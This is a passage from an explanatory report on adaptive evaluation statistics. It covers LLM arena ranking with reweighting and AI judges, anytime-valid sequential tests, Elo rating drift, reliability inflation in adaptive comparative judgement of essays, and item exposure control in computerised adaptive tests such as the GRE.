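| Share of battles: A–B, B–C, C–A | A–B gap, unweighted | A–B gap, reweighted | A–C gap, unweighted | A–C gap, reweighted |
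|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 3.8 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 3.5 | 16.5 | 24.6 | 25.9 |

An arena may concentrate battles on two close competitors, A and B, to estimate their gap more precisely. This works for the unweighted estimate, but after reweighting, the estimate is less precise than an even schedule would give. This happens because the target counts the two models' results against C as heavily as their results against each other, and the platform has collected few battles with C.

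Someone who only wants to know how often A beats B can avoid this drawback by using the raw win rate from the 8,000 battles between them. That rate doesn't place either model in a wider ranking.

### Selection rules with known and unknown probabilities

Choosing pairs adaptively does not by itself bias a ranking. If the Bradley-Terry model is true and the platform chooses each pair using only the results already recorded, the probability of the whole record is a product of two parts, one for the platform's choices and one for the voters' answers. The first part doesn't contain the unknown scores, so it doesn't affect which scores fit best. For the same reason, anyone estimating ability from an adaptive test can ignore the rule that selected the items, as long as the item response model is correct.

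If the statistical model is wrong, the evaluator needs the selection probabilities, and knowing how often each pair was selected overall may not be enough. Suppose half of all prompts are about code. A beats B 70% of the time on code and 50% on everything else, so its overall win rate is 60%. The platform selects this pair with probability 0.8 on code prompts and 0.2 on others. Four fifths of the votes on the pair are then about code, so A's raw win rate is 66%.

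The platform chooses the pair for half of all prompts. An analyst who knows only that overall frequency would give every vote a weight of two, which leaves the win rate at 66%. Knowing the probability for each prompt lets the analyst weight code votes by 1.25 and the others by 5, which restores the correct 60%.

Recording the selection probabilities doesn't help if visitors pick the models themselves. They may already expect one to do well on their prompt, and their choice then depends on information that the platform never sees. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, rule this out by requiring that, given the prompt and the recorded history, the choice of pair does not depend on how the person would vote. A platform meets this condition by drawing the pair at random, with probabilities that it computes from its records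 and saves.

### Using an AI judge to reduce the noise

Sargent and colleagues try to recover some of the precision lost to reweighting. Human votes are scarce, but a platform has many prompts without votes, and another language model can cheaply predict which answers people would prefer. These predictions may be systematically biased, so the method, PP-Rank, uses the human votes to correct them.

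For the win rate of a single pair, the method reduces to

λ × (judge's average prediction on unrated prompts) + average over all battles of (1/q) × (vote − λ × judge's prediction)

where battles between other pairs count as zero in the second average, and λ sets how much to rely on the judge. With λ = 1, suppose the judge predicts that A wins 70% of the time on the unrated prompts. On the prompts where people have voted, the judge's predictions for A are 8 percentage points too high on average. The estimate is then 62%. Whatever bias the judge has appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels on average.

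The variance falls because the large weight 1/q now multiplies the difference between the vote and the prediction. If the judge's predictions explain half the variation in people's votes, the effect is roughly that of doubling the pair's selection probability, provided unrated prompts are plentiful. Sargent and colleagues estimate the best λ from the data, so a useless judge gets a λ near zero. They prove that in large samples the total variance of the estimates is never higher than with reweighted human votes alone.

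The researchers tested the method on about 64,000 prompts from a public dataset with answers from ten language models. The judge's predictions were based on the average scores of ten AI judges. The dataset has no human votes comparing pairs of answers, so they simulated votes with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answer people prefer. They made about 27.5% of the simulated votes ties, to resemble Arena's rate. Each trial had 10,000 battles and 30,000 more prompts that had only the judge's predictions.

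They compared four matchmaking rules over 1,000 trials each. Every rule drew a pair uniformly at random 10% of the time. For the remaining battles, one rule chose pairs among the five current leaders, one favoured pairs with close scores, one used Arena's 2024 method, and one tripled the weight of models in the top 30%. The researchers computed 90% confidence intervals for all 45 gaps between the models' scores. The next table gives the lowest coverage among the 45 gaps, where coverage is how often the interval contained the true gap.

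| Matchmaking rule | Human votes, unweighted | Human votes, reweighted | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five current leaders | 40% | 88% | 88% |
| Close scores | 50% | 87% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Top 30% favoured | 72% | 88% | 88% |

Under close matching, a nominal 90% interval from an unweighted fit missed the true gap half the time for the worst-affected pair. Arena's 2024 rule did little harm because it spread battles almost evenly in this simulation. Using the judge alone gave 0% coverage under every rule. PPI++, an earlier method that combines judge predictions with human labels but assumes independent sampling, also had 0% coverage under the first two rules.

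PP-Rank reduced the mean squared error of the scores by 30% to 36% compared with reweighted human votes. When the selection rule favoured the five leading models, PP-Rank's intervals were 19% narrower, and it ranked all ten models correctly in 36% of trials instead of 29%.

A smaller experiment with 200 trials per method tested whether the evaluator could establish which model was best. With uniform pairing and reweighted human votes, the evaluator could do so in 38% of trials. Favouring pairs with at least one model that could still be the best raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%. Adaptive selection can thus make up for the loss from reweighting when it targets a specific question and continues to sample many pairs.

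Because the votes were simulated, these numbers may not carry over to real arenas. The damage to an unweighted fit depends on how far preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model, and a reward model's preferences may depart from it more or less than people's do. The judge may also predict a reward model's preferences better than a human visitor's. The precision gained from the judge is therefore less certain than the failure of unweighted intervals, which follows mathematically whenever the Bradley-Terry model is wrong and the schedule is uneven.

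### Why some random sampling has to remain

An arena might stop showing certain pairs because weak models annoy visitors and expensive models cost money. If an automated judge could reproduce every human vote, the platform could estimate the ranking without human voting. Real judges can't do this, because two people may disagree about the same two answers.

Sargent and colleagues prove that, when votes are noisy, letting a pair's selection probability shrink to zero limits how well its win rate can be estimated. If the pair's win probability is the same on every prompt and strictly between 0 and 1, no estimator of its win rate can both have an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the total number of battles and stay stable under slight changes in voters' preferences. A fixed outside judge doesn't remove this limit.

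If the platform chooses a pair with probability 1/√t at battle t, the pair collects about 2,000 votes in the first million battles and 20,000 in the first 100 million. With a constant probability of 1%, it would collect about 10,000 and a million. With the declining probability, the estimated win rate can still approach the true one, but far more slowly.

A good judge does let the platform use less random sampling. Sargent and colleagues derive a rule that lowers the minimum selection probability until this cancels the judge's benefit. They tested it in a separate simulation of four models priced at $40, $3, $0.16 and $0.07 per million tokens, in which the matchmaking rule favored the two cheapest. With a judge that output the true preference probabilities, the cost fell by 53%, and precision was slightly better than with reweighted votes alone. As the judge's quality declined, the saving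 fell to 41%, 14%, 2% and 0.2%. Most of the saving was gone when the judge was halfway between perfect and uninformative.

### Stopping when the result looks clear

In an adaptive evaluation, the evaluator uses earlier results to choose when to stop as well as what to compare. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the evaluator computes it once, after a number of trials fixed in advance. Each additional check adds another chance of missing. For two equally strong models, checking halfway and again at the end raises the chance of declaring a false winner from 5% to about 8%. An evaluator who checks after every vote and keeps collecting votes indefinitely is certain to find a false winner eventually.

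Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 benchmark items. They checked the ranking 200 times per run, using standard methods designed to make a false statement in at most 5% of runs. The methods made at least one false statement in 30% or 51% of runs, depending on the statistical test. When the ranking was checked only once, at a planned point, the same tests made a false statement in less than 4% of runs.

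Exact ties are the worst case. When the six models differed by small amounts, with gaps as narrow as 0.4 percentage points, the error rates fell to 5% and 12%. For the top twenty models on six real benchmarks, standard methods made a false statement in at most 4% of the random question orders. That figure excludes the results of a test for yes-or-no answers on the one benchmark with graded scores, where the test does not apply. Repeated checking does the most harm among nearly equal models, and close matching selects those same models.

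Adaptive tests of a single model have a related problem. *CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues) points out that an interval may not have its stated 95% coverage when evaluators keep updating it and use it to decide when to stop. Stopping at a chosen precision is usually safer than stopping when one model is clearly ahead, because precision depends mainly on the number of trials and much less on which model is leading.

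### Tests that allow constant checking

An anytime-valid method keeps its error rate no matter how often the evaluator checks the results or when they stop. Many of these methods use an imaginary gambler. To test whether A is better than B, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fifth of their current money on A in every battle. A win for A multiplies the money by 1.2, and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If A wins at most half the time, the money cannot grow on average.

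By Ville's inequality, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can check the balance after every vote and declare A better once it reaches 20. This takes roughly 150 battles if A really wins 60% of the time, and about 3,700 if A wins 52% of the time and the stake is suited to that smaller advantage. Since the evaluator doesn't know the true win rate, practical methods divide the money among several stakes or adjust the stake as votes come in.

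*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to arenas. Its method, SERPANT, runs a separate test for each claim that one model beats another. It uses past results to choose the next comparison, as in a tournament, and can also look only for the top k models. Adaptive pairing doesn't invalidate the tests, because each gambler's balance changes only when its pair of models meets, and a model with no advantage over its opponent has none in any battle, whenever the platform arranges it. This requires each pair to receive prompts drawn from the same population, but doesn't require a Bradley-Terry model.

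Testing more pairs creates more opportunities for error, so Gu and colleagues divide the allowed error among all the possible claims. Six models give 30 claims, since each pair has two directions, and the gambler must reach 600 units instead of 20. With 100 models there are 9,900 claims and the threshold is 198,000. The gambler's money grows exponentially when the bet is good, so the number of battles needed rises much more slowly than the threshold. Detecting a 60% win rate between two models takes about 320 battles between them when six models are being ranked, and about 610 when 100 are.

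Gu and colleagues also infer some results by transitivity. If the tests establish that A beats B and B beats C, the method adds that A beats C. In the three-model cycle, that conclusion would be false even though both direct tests were right. A cautious evaluator could publish the directly tested claims separately from the inferred ones.

Choosing prompts adaptively also requires reweighting. After each vote, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues multiply the gambler's money by the prompt's share of the target population divided by the probability of choosing that prompt. They keep this probability above zero for every prompt, and the error guarantee holds even if they predict poorly which prompts will be useful.

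The most useful prompts for finding a winner are those on which people clearly prefer one model's answer. If people would split 50–50 over the answers to a prompt, their votes don't show which model is better. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used three stored sets of preferences to test a rule that favours such uncertain prompts. It needed fewer votes than random selection in only 12%, 38% and 17% of trials. Their own rule, which used a language model to predict which prompts would produce a clear preference, needed fewer in 57% to 59%, a modest advantage.

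They then used these pairwise tests inside a sorting algorithm, which avoids comparing every pair. With quicksort, the procedure used 7% to 22% of the stored votes, and its rankings agreed with the votes nearly as well as a Bradley-Terry fit to all of them. The largest shortfall was 1.6 percentage points, on a set of arena votes for 46 models. Prompt selection alone was only slightly better than random choice, so most of the saving probably came from sorting and from stopping each comparison early.

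Anytime-valid tests can leave more comparisons unresolved than tests planned for a single look. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on a benchmark ranking. Five pairs remained unresolved under a threshold that allows continuous checking, one more than with a single planned test. Khosravi and Huo found that, at a planned look after a quarter of a benchmark, standard methods could establish up to eight percentage points more of the true differences than their own method. By the halfway point, their method matched or beat the best standard one on five of six benchmarks. It requires questions in random order, so it cannot be combined with an adaptive test that picks each item by difficulty.

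Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combine anytime-valid intervals for a single model with a rule for choosing that model's questions. On several synthetic datasets, they found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes did better than the more adaptive rules.

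## Simulations and an essay-judging trial of adaptive pairing

Adaptive pairing can distort scores even when the Rasch or Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Education researchers have shown this in simulations, where they know every true ability, and in a trial where examiners judged real essays. They found that ratings updated after every answer can keep drifting apart and, separately, that the usual measure of a ranking's reliability can be far too high.

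### Ratings that never settle

Bolsinova and colleagues simulated a learning system with 1,000 students and 200 items. They generated every answer with the Rasch model and kept each student's ability constant. Each student gave 1,000 answers, and the researchers ran the simulation 500 times. They varied whether the system kept item difficulties at their true values or updated them with the Elo rule alongside the students' ratings, and whether it chose items at random or adaptively. In the main adaptive runs, the system favoured items that the student had a 70% chance of passing according to the current ratings.

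| | Random selection | Adaptive selection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed difficulties | Ratings settle close to the true values | Ratings settle close to the true values, and soonest |
| Updated difficulties | Ratings settle, with more noise and bias | Ratings keep spreading apart |

Adaptive selection did little harm and saved time when the difficulties were known. But when the system had to learn them as it went, adaptive selection made strong students' ratings keep rising and weak students' ratings keep falling.

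The researchers then let the system choose items using the true abilities and difficulties. Strong students still got hard items, but the spreading stopped. The spreading therefore comes from choosing items using ratings that contain errors.

Suppose a student has a true ability of 2 and a correct rating of 2, and the system looks for items with a rating of 2. Most items in the pool are easier than that. Say that 30 items have a true difficulty of 1.5 and 10 have a true difficulty of 2.5, and that half of each group has a rating 0.5 too high and the other half 0.5 too low. Twenty items then have a rating of 2, but 15 of them really belong at 1.5 and only five at 2.5. The ratings move apart as follows:

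- The student passes the easier items 62% of the time and the harder ones 38% of the time, which averages 56% over the 20 items.
- The Elo formula expects 50%, because the student and the items all have a rating of 2. With K at 0.3, the student gains about 0.018 per answer on average, although the rating was right to begin with.
- Hard items rise for the same reason. An item with a correct rating of 2 mostly meets students whose ratings are too high. They fail it more often than the formula expects.
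- At the other end of the scale, weak students mostly get items that are harder than their ratings suggest, so the students' ratings fall. Easy items mostly meet students who are better than their ratings suggest, and these items' ratings fall too.

The net effect is a flow of points from the weak end of the scale to the strong end.

Rating errors usually correct themselves, but errors shared by a student and an item are hard to detect. If a strong student and a hard item are both rated 0.5 too high, the gap between them is still right, so their results against each other look normal. An easy item with a correct rating would expose the error, because the student would fail it more often than the inflated rating predicts, but the adaptive rule seldom picks such an item. If the difficulties stay fixed at their true values, any item can expose an inflated rating, and the student's rating falls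 back.

A larger K made the spreading worse, because each answer then moves the ratings further and leaves larger errors for the selection rule to act on. The spreading was also worst when the system aimed for a 50% pass rate. A likely reason is that even contests are the most sensitive to rating errors, the same property that makes them informative. If an item is 0.5 easier than its rating, a student's pass rate rises from 50% to 62%, but at a target of 90% it would rise only to 94%.

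### Two sets of ratings

Bolsinova and colleagues propose a fix called parallel Elo, which gives every student and every item two ratings. For one answer, the system picks the item using the first set of ratings and updates the second set. For the next answer, it does the reverse. An item whose first rating is too high by chance may still come up too often, but the answers then change only its second rating, which has independent errors. Both students and items need two ratings for this to work.

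With parallel Elo the ratings settled, but they took about five times as long as single ratings with random selection, partly because each rating uses only half the answers. They also had slightly more bias and noise. However, the correlation between the two sets of ratings gives an estimate of reliability. The researchers also considered choosing items by old ratings, but the system would often have to go back more than a hundred answers to find ratings whose errors were unrelated to those of the current ratings.

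Hofman, Brinkhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking with (Un)Certainty*, found the same drift in a smaller simulation with 200 players, 50 items and a pass rate of about 50%. The variance of the ratings passed its true value about a fifth of the way through the run and kept rising. They also found that the ratings of subtraction items spread out between January 2013 and September 2017 on Math Garden, a Dutch website where children practise arithmetic and both the children and the items have Elo ratings.

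The children were learning, so real data can't isolate the cause as a simulation can. The effect was also small. Bolsinova and colleagues report that the spread of ability ratings grew by about 3% in four years. They suggest that many real systems reduce K over time, especially for items, which leaves the difficulties almost fixed. Hofman and colleagues add that the inflation doesn't change the order of players and items. Math Garden could therefore still choose suitable exercises, but a rating from 2017 could not be safely compared with one from 2013.

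Their remedy, Urnings, stores each rating as the share of green marbles in an imaginary urn. An answer may replace one marble with one of a different colour. The system sometimes cancels the swap, with a probability that depends on how the swap would change the chance of choosing the same pair again. In a simulation with 500 players and 100 items, the spread of the ratings held steady, and the 95% intervals contained the true value for 95.2% of players and 92% of items. Hofman and colleagues note that Glicko and TrueSkill don't correct for adaptive matchmaking.

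### High reliability from random judgements

Examiners can rank essays much as an arena ranks AI models. In comparative judgement, judges choose the better of two essays, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns their choices into scores. Adaptive comparative judgement pairs essays whose current scores are close. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays this way and reported a reliability of 0.97.

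*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early version of the method, in which 28 judges compared 357 portfolios of pupils' design work. The first round paired portfolios at random, and the next three paired portfolios with equal numbers of wins, as in the Swiss system. After that, the system refitted the scores after each round and looked for pairs whose scores were 0.67 units apart, so that the better portfolio would win two times out of three. The judges compared less than 6% of the possible pairs, and the reported reliability was 0.95.

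This figure is the scale separation reliability, for which *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) gives the formula

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

Reliability is supposed to be the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. The portfolios' scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, which gives a reliability of (9 − 0.45)/9 = 0.95. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and the same standard error, it would have been 0.80. Stretching the scores therefore raises the coefficient unless the standard errors grow in proportion.

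Adaptive pairing can spread the scores out even if the judges decide by tossing a coin. An essay that wins 14 of 20 tosses against average opponents gets a score of log(14/6), or 0.85. Under adaptive pairing, an essay that wins its first few tosses then meets others that have also been lucky. If those opponents all have scores of 1, the same 14 wins give the essay a score of 1.85. The standard error is about 0.49 in both cases, because it depends on the number of comparisons and how evenly matched the essays appeared.

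In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) simulated adaptive judging with random data and obtained reliabilities above 0.8, even though the true reliability was zero.

### A trial with 150 essays

Alastair Pollitt, a leading advocate of the adaptive method, objected that such simulations did not represent real judging. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, therefore ran a trial with essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. Eighteen examiners judged 150 essays in adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 comparisons per essay. Examiners from the same group also compared every possible pair among 20 of the essays. Sixteen other examiners judged all 150 essays in random pairs, with about 13 comparisons per essay.

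The adaptive study had a reported reliability of 0.97. The all-play-all comparisons, which showed how far adaptive pairing had stretched the scale, gave 0.82, and random pairing gave 0.70. The gap between 0.82 and 0.70 may mean that adaptive pairing added some real precision, but the adaptive and random studies had different judges.

The scores can also be checked against other marks. Vitello and Bramley found that scores from random pairing correlated slightly better than the adaptive scores with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, compared the same scores with the students' marks in other assessments. The adaptive scores correlated at 0.51 with marks for English coursework and 0.58 with marks for English literature, compared with 0.57 and 0.61 for the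 scores from random pairing.

Random error weakens correlations, so more reliable scores should correlate better with other measures. Benton and Gallacher put the reliability of the random study at 0.72. If the adaptive study's reliability had been 0.97, its correlations should have been roughly 0.66 and 0.71, about 16% higher than those for random pairing. With only 121 to 128 students in each comparison, the small advantage of random pairing could be chance. But adaptive pairing did not show the large advantage expected from the reliability coefficients.

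### Why refitting all the scores is not enough

The essay trial fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons at once, as Arena does, rather than using Elo updates. The scores were still too far apart. Hamilton and Tawn (2024) investigated why in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*.

The selection rule affects which results are likely to occur, but not which scores best fit a given set of results. When two strong essays are paired, one must win, and the fit then gives it a very high score for beating a strong opponent. Adaptive pairing produces many more of these results. The effect of luck averages out with enough comparisons, but 14 per essay are too few.

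Estimates from small samples also tend to exaggerate the gaps between essays. If two essays are 0.5 units apart and judges compare them ten times, the best-fitting gap averages about 0.54, excluding the rare cases where one essay wins every time. With 100 comparisons, the average overestimate is only about 0.005. If the schedule mostly pairs neighbouring essays, these overestimates add up along the scale.

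With so little data, analysts usually add a correction to the fit to avoid infinite scores and reduce bias. Hamilton and Tawn tested four corrections:

- The win-rate correction, which they describe as the most common in comparative judgement, takes a fraction of a win from essays that have won more than half their comparisons and adds a fraction to those that have won less than half.
- The average-opponent correction gives every essay a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss against an imaginary average essay.
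- The all-opponents correction gives every essay a tiny fraction of a win and of a loss against each of the others.
- Firth's correction is a general formula for removing most of the small-sample bias.

The simulations covered assessments of 100 essays with 20 comparisons each. With random pairing, all four corrections worked well. With Swiss pairing, all four still left the strongest essays' scores too high and the weakest essays' scores too low, but the error was much smaller with the all-opponents correction.

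The win-rate correction fails because Swiss pairing keeps everyone's win rate close to one half. For example, a strong essay might win 12 of its 20 comparisons against other strong essays, but have a 95% chance of beating an average essay in the full set. With Hamilton and Tawn's settings, the win-rate correction subtracts only 0.06 of a win, while the all-opponents correction subtracts 0.27 because it depends on how the essay would do against all the others.

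Hamilton and Tawn then applied the corrections to the 150 real essays. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores. The three columns should agree, since the essays were the same throughout.

| Correction | Adaptive pairing | Random pairing | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | infinite scores | 1.52 |
| Firth | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Win rate | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Average opponent | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
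| All opponents | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| All opponents, stronger setting | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Without a correction, scores from adaptive pairing were about three times as spread out as scores from the combined data. The stronger all-opponents correction brought the spread under adaptive pairing close to that of the combined data, but it shrank the scores from random pairing too much. The right correction strength therefore depends on how adaptive the schedule is, which the analyst may not know in advance.

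Hamilton and Tawn prefer a bootstrap, which estimates the bias by simulation and subtracts it. The analyst first fits the scores as usual, then treats them as true and simulates the whole exercise many times, including the adaptive choice of pairs, refitting the scores each time. If an essay's original score is 3.0 and its refitted scores average 3.8, the procedure has added about 0.8, so the corrected score is 2.2. In simulations with Swiss pairing, the bootstrap brought the bias close to zero, whichever of the four corrections they started from.

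The bootstrap works only if the analyst knows exactly how the system chose the pairs. Hamilton and Tawn could not use it on the essay trial, because the specification of the scheduling algorithm was not available.

### The developers' reply

The developers of adaptive judging accepted that the problem was real. According to Kimbell, the software company Digital Assess had two teams of judges rank the same International Baccalaureate essays. The reliability coefficient was 0.95. If that had been right, the two rankings should have correlated at about 0.95, but the correlation was only 0.64. Two earlier studies in mathematics had found much better agreement, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 and coefficients around 0.9.

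Rangel-Smith and Lynch simulated the algorithm in 2018 and found that the inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges were poor at telling the pieces of work apart. When judges could tell them apart well, adaptive pairing reached a given level of true reliability ten rounds sooner than random pairing. They recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 units between paired pieces, and advised against trusting the coefficient before round 15 with the smaller gap or round 12 with the larger one.

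Kimbell reports that Bramley considered a gap of 1.5 and a minimum of 15 rounds sensible, but also asked, "is adaptivity worth it?" The gain appears small under the information formula. If the quality of the work has a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley thought realistic, a random pair gives 0.125 units of information on average, while a pair with a gap of 1.5 gives 0.149. A pair with a gap of 2.5 gives 0.070, which is less than the random average.

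Kimbell answers that users should reduce adaptivity instead of abandoning it. Hamilton and Tawn also want to keep it, and argue that better estimation would make it safe. They report that No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme because of the inflated coefficients.

RM Compare, the current version of the software that Kimbell describes, uses the modified algorithm. RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* cites a 2025 study of spoken language in which coefficients of at least 0.90 went with strong split-half reliability. Researchers estimate split-half reliability by dividing the judgements into two groups and comparing the resulting scores. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, by Kinnear, Jones and Davies, lists it as one of the two widely used reliability estimates. The split-half result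 is better evidence than the coefficient alone, but it comes from one kind of task.

The company's advice on workload is harder to defend. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* recommends planning for around ten comparisons per item in high-stakes sessions and continuing only if the coefficient is still below 0.8. That is fewer than the 12 to 15 rounds that Rangel-Smith and Lynch thought necessary for a trustworthy coefficient. Under this rule, an inflated coefficient can also end a session too early. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* recommends 41 comparisons per item, based on simulations with mostly random pairs.

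### Which results apply to AI evaluation

Elo ratings drift endlessly only if the system updates both sides after each match, keeps making sizeable updates and chooses pairs by the current ratings. An adaptive benchmark with fixed, calibrated difficulties doesn't meet these conditions. It corresponds to the fixed-adaptive simulation, in which the ratings settled soonest. A benchmark that revised its difficulties after every model's answer and used them to choose the next item would be at risk of drift.

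An arena that refits all its scores at once also avoids the endless drift. If new votes lower an opponent's score, the refit also reduces the credit other models got for beating it. Elo never recalculates old matches, so points won from an overrated opponent stay with the winner until later results remove them. Parallel chains are therefore a remedy for arenas that update ratings match by match.

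The bias Hamilton and Tawn found applies to arenas that refit their scores, but mainly when votes are scarce. It is roughly inversely proportional to the number of votes, so it should be small for a model with Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes. A new model with 20 votes, or a ranking for a rare language or topic, more closely resembles the essay trial. This bias is separate from the one that reweighting corrects.

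An arena operator can use the bootstrap by rerunning its own matchmaking code on simulated votes. Outside analysts would need the operator to publish the matchmaking rule along with the votes.

The reliability coefficient can be misleading under either kind of scoring because it is calculated only from the spread of the scores and their standard errors. A safer check is to collect a second, independent set of votes with random pairing and see whether the two sets give similar scores.

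## What happened in large human testing and gaming systems

The information formulas do not account for examinees remembering questions and passing them on. Testing programmes that chose items mainly by how much information they provided discovered this problem within a few years. Chess federations and game companies have had other problems, with newcomers, improving players and people who lose on purpose.

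### A few items in most of the tests

Four large American testing programmes together gave a few hundred computerised tests in 1990 and more than a million in 1999. Wainer (2000), who worked at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the country's biggest test maker, reviewed that decade in *CATs*. He reported that 15 to 20% of the items in a pool commonly made up more than half of the items examinees saw.

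The selection rule causes this heavy use of a few items. If everyone starts at the same estimate and the rule always selects the most informative item, everyone gets the same first item. The second item is then one of two, depending on whether the first answer was correct, and the third is one of at most four. The first five questions can therefore come from at most 31 items, however large the pool. The rule also selects highly discriminating items ahead of others of similar difficulty, because information grows with the square of discrimination.

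In *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing*, Su, Choe and Chang (2025) simulated adaptive versions of a 120-item personality questionnaire, with 100 sessions at each of several ability levels. With maximum-information selection, the sessions used only 8 different items when the test had 5 questions, and 25 when it had 20.

An overused item gets easier as people learn its answer, but its recorded difficulty stays the same. Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007) point out in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* that this raises ability estimates and makes the test less valid. The testing programme has also paid for many other items that hardly anyone sees.

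### How the GRE's questions leaked

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American graduate schools use in admissions, moved to computers in 1992 and became adaptive in 1993, according to *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014). The paper version was available four times a year with new questions each time, while the computer version ran almost every day from a pool of questions that changed much less often.

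In 1994 Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent people to take the computer test once each and remember what they could. The Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994) reported that 20 people came back with 70% to 80% of the test's questions. Later reports give the number of people as 22, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams* adds that they took the test in nine cities. ETS halted computer testing for the last week of December, promised to show each question to a smaller share of examinees, and sued Kaplan. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reported that Kaplan settled in January 1998, paying $150,000 and agreeing not to copy questions again.

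*ETS and Test Cheating*, published by FairTest, a campaign group critical of ETS, describes a deposition by ETS president Nancy Cole. She acknowledged that in November 1994 one or two good memorisers could have given a later examinee a substantial advantage. She was also concerned about how much the Kaplan employees' tests overlapped.

A simple calculation separates the effect of overlap from the effect of pool size. Suppose each test has 30 items from a pool of 300, and the memorisers forget nothing. In one version, every item appears equally often. In the other, a fifth of the pool supplies half of each test, which is close to the pattern Wainer described. The table shows the average share of the next examinee's test that the memorisers already know.

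| Memorisers | Even use of the pool | Uneven use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 16% |
| 3 | 27% | 38% |
| 10 | 65% | 71% |
| 22 | 90% | 88% |

Spreading the items evenly helps against a few memorisers but not against 22. A pool of 3,000 evenly used items would reduce the last figure to 20%. But in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law* (2000), Wainer argues that a larger pool can't solve the problem by itself, because usage is so uneven. A programme also has to change how it selects items.

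Time limits caused a separate problem because strong examinees get harder questions, which can take longer to answer. Hoff (1999), in *Testing ETS*, described an examinee who scored 300 out of 800 on the adaptive GRE's analytical section and 690 on paper a month later. The examinee believed that doing well early on had led to harder, slower questions, so she ran out of time and had to guess. Hoff described such cases as rare, but ETS was planning to spend $6 million to $8 million on research into its adaptive tests.

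### Limiting how often an item appears

The best-known form of exposure control is the Sympson-Hetter method, from 1985. It separates selecting an item from actually giving it to the examinee:

- The designers set a maximum exposure rate, for example 20% of examinees.
- They simulate many tests and count how often the rule selects each item. Suppose it selects one item in half of the tests.
- They give that item an exposure parameter of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. An item that the rule selects in fewer than 20% of tests gets a parameter of 1.
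- When the rule selects the item in a real test, the computer administers it with probability 0.4. Otherwise it sets the item aside for that examinee and tries the next most informative one.
- This makes other items more popular, so the designers repeat the simulation and adjust the parameters until the exposure rates settle near the limit.

How much precision is lost depends on how good the substitutes are. Suppose the selected item has a discrimination of 2, its substitute has one of 1.5, and the difficulty of both matches the examinee's ability. The items then provide 1.00 and 0.56 units of information. With a parameter of 0.4, the selected item is given 40% of the time, so the average is 0.74, a loss of about a quarter at that step. The loss is small if the pool has many items of nearly equal quality.

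A cap also doesn't bring neglected items into use. In a simulation reported in *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the GPC Model* (Leroux and Dodd, 2016), Sympson-Hetter left 27% to 28% of one pool unused and 45% to 50% of another. Adding a random component to item selection and restricting overused items brought every item in both pools into use. An overall cap can also miss heavy use within one group. If everyone in the top tenth of examinees, and nobody else, gets the same hard item, its exposure rate is only 10%, but anyone in that group who learns it in advance is sure to be asked it. Some programmes therefore also cap exposure at each ability level.

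Other methods choose items partly at random. Georgiadou and colleagues describe one that picks the first item at random from the five most informative, the second from the top four, and so on. From the fifth question onward, it always picks the most informative item. Choosing randomly early on loses little precision because the ability estimate is still too rough to identify the best item. Saving highly discriminating items for later in the test protects against wrong early estimates and also spreads out their use.

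### Content quotas and adapting by section

A test maker also has to cover the syllabus. A quota might require a certain number of algebra and geometry questions, even if the most informative unused questions are all about algebra. Wainer observed that sometimes the only questions left on a topic are much too easy or too hard.

A Rasch item two units away from the examinee's ability gives 42% as much information as a matched one. If subject quotas force a quarter of the items to be that far off, the test loses about 15% of its information and needs about 17% more items to compensate. Without quotas, two examinees with the same score might have taken tests of different subjects.

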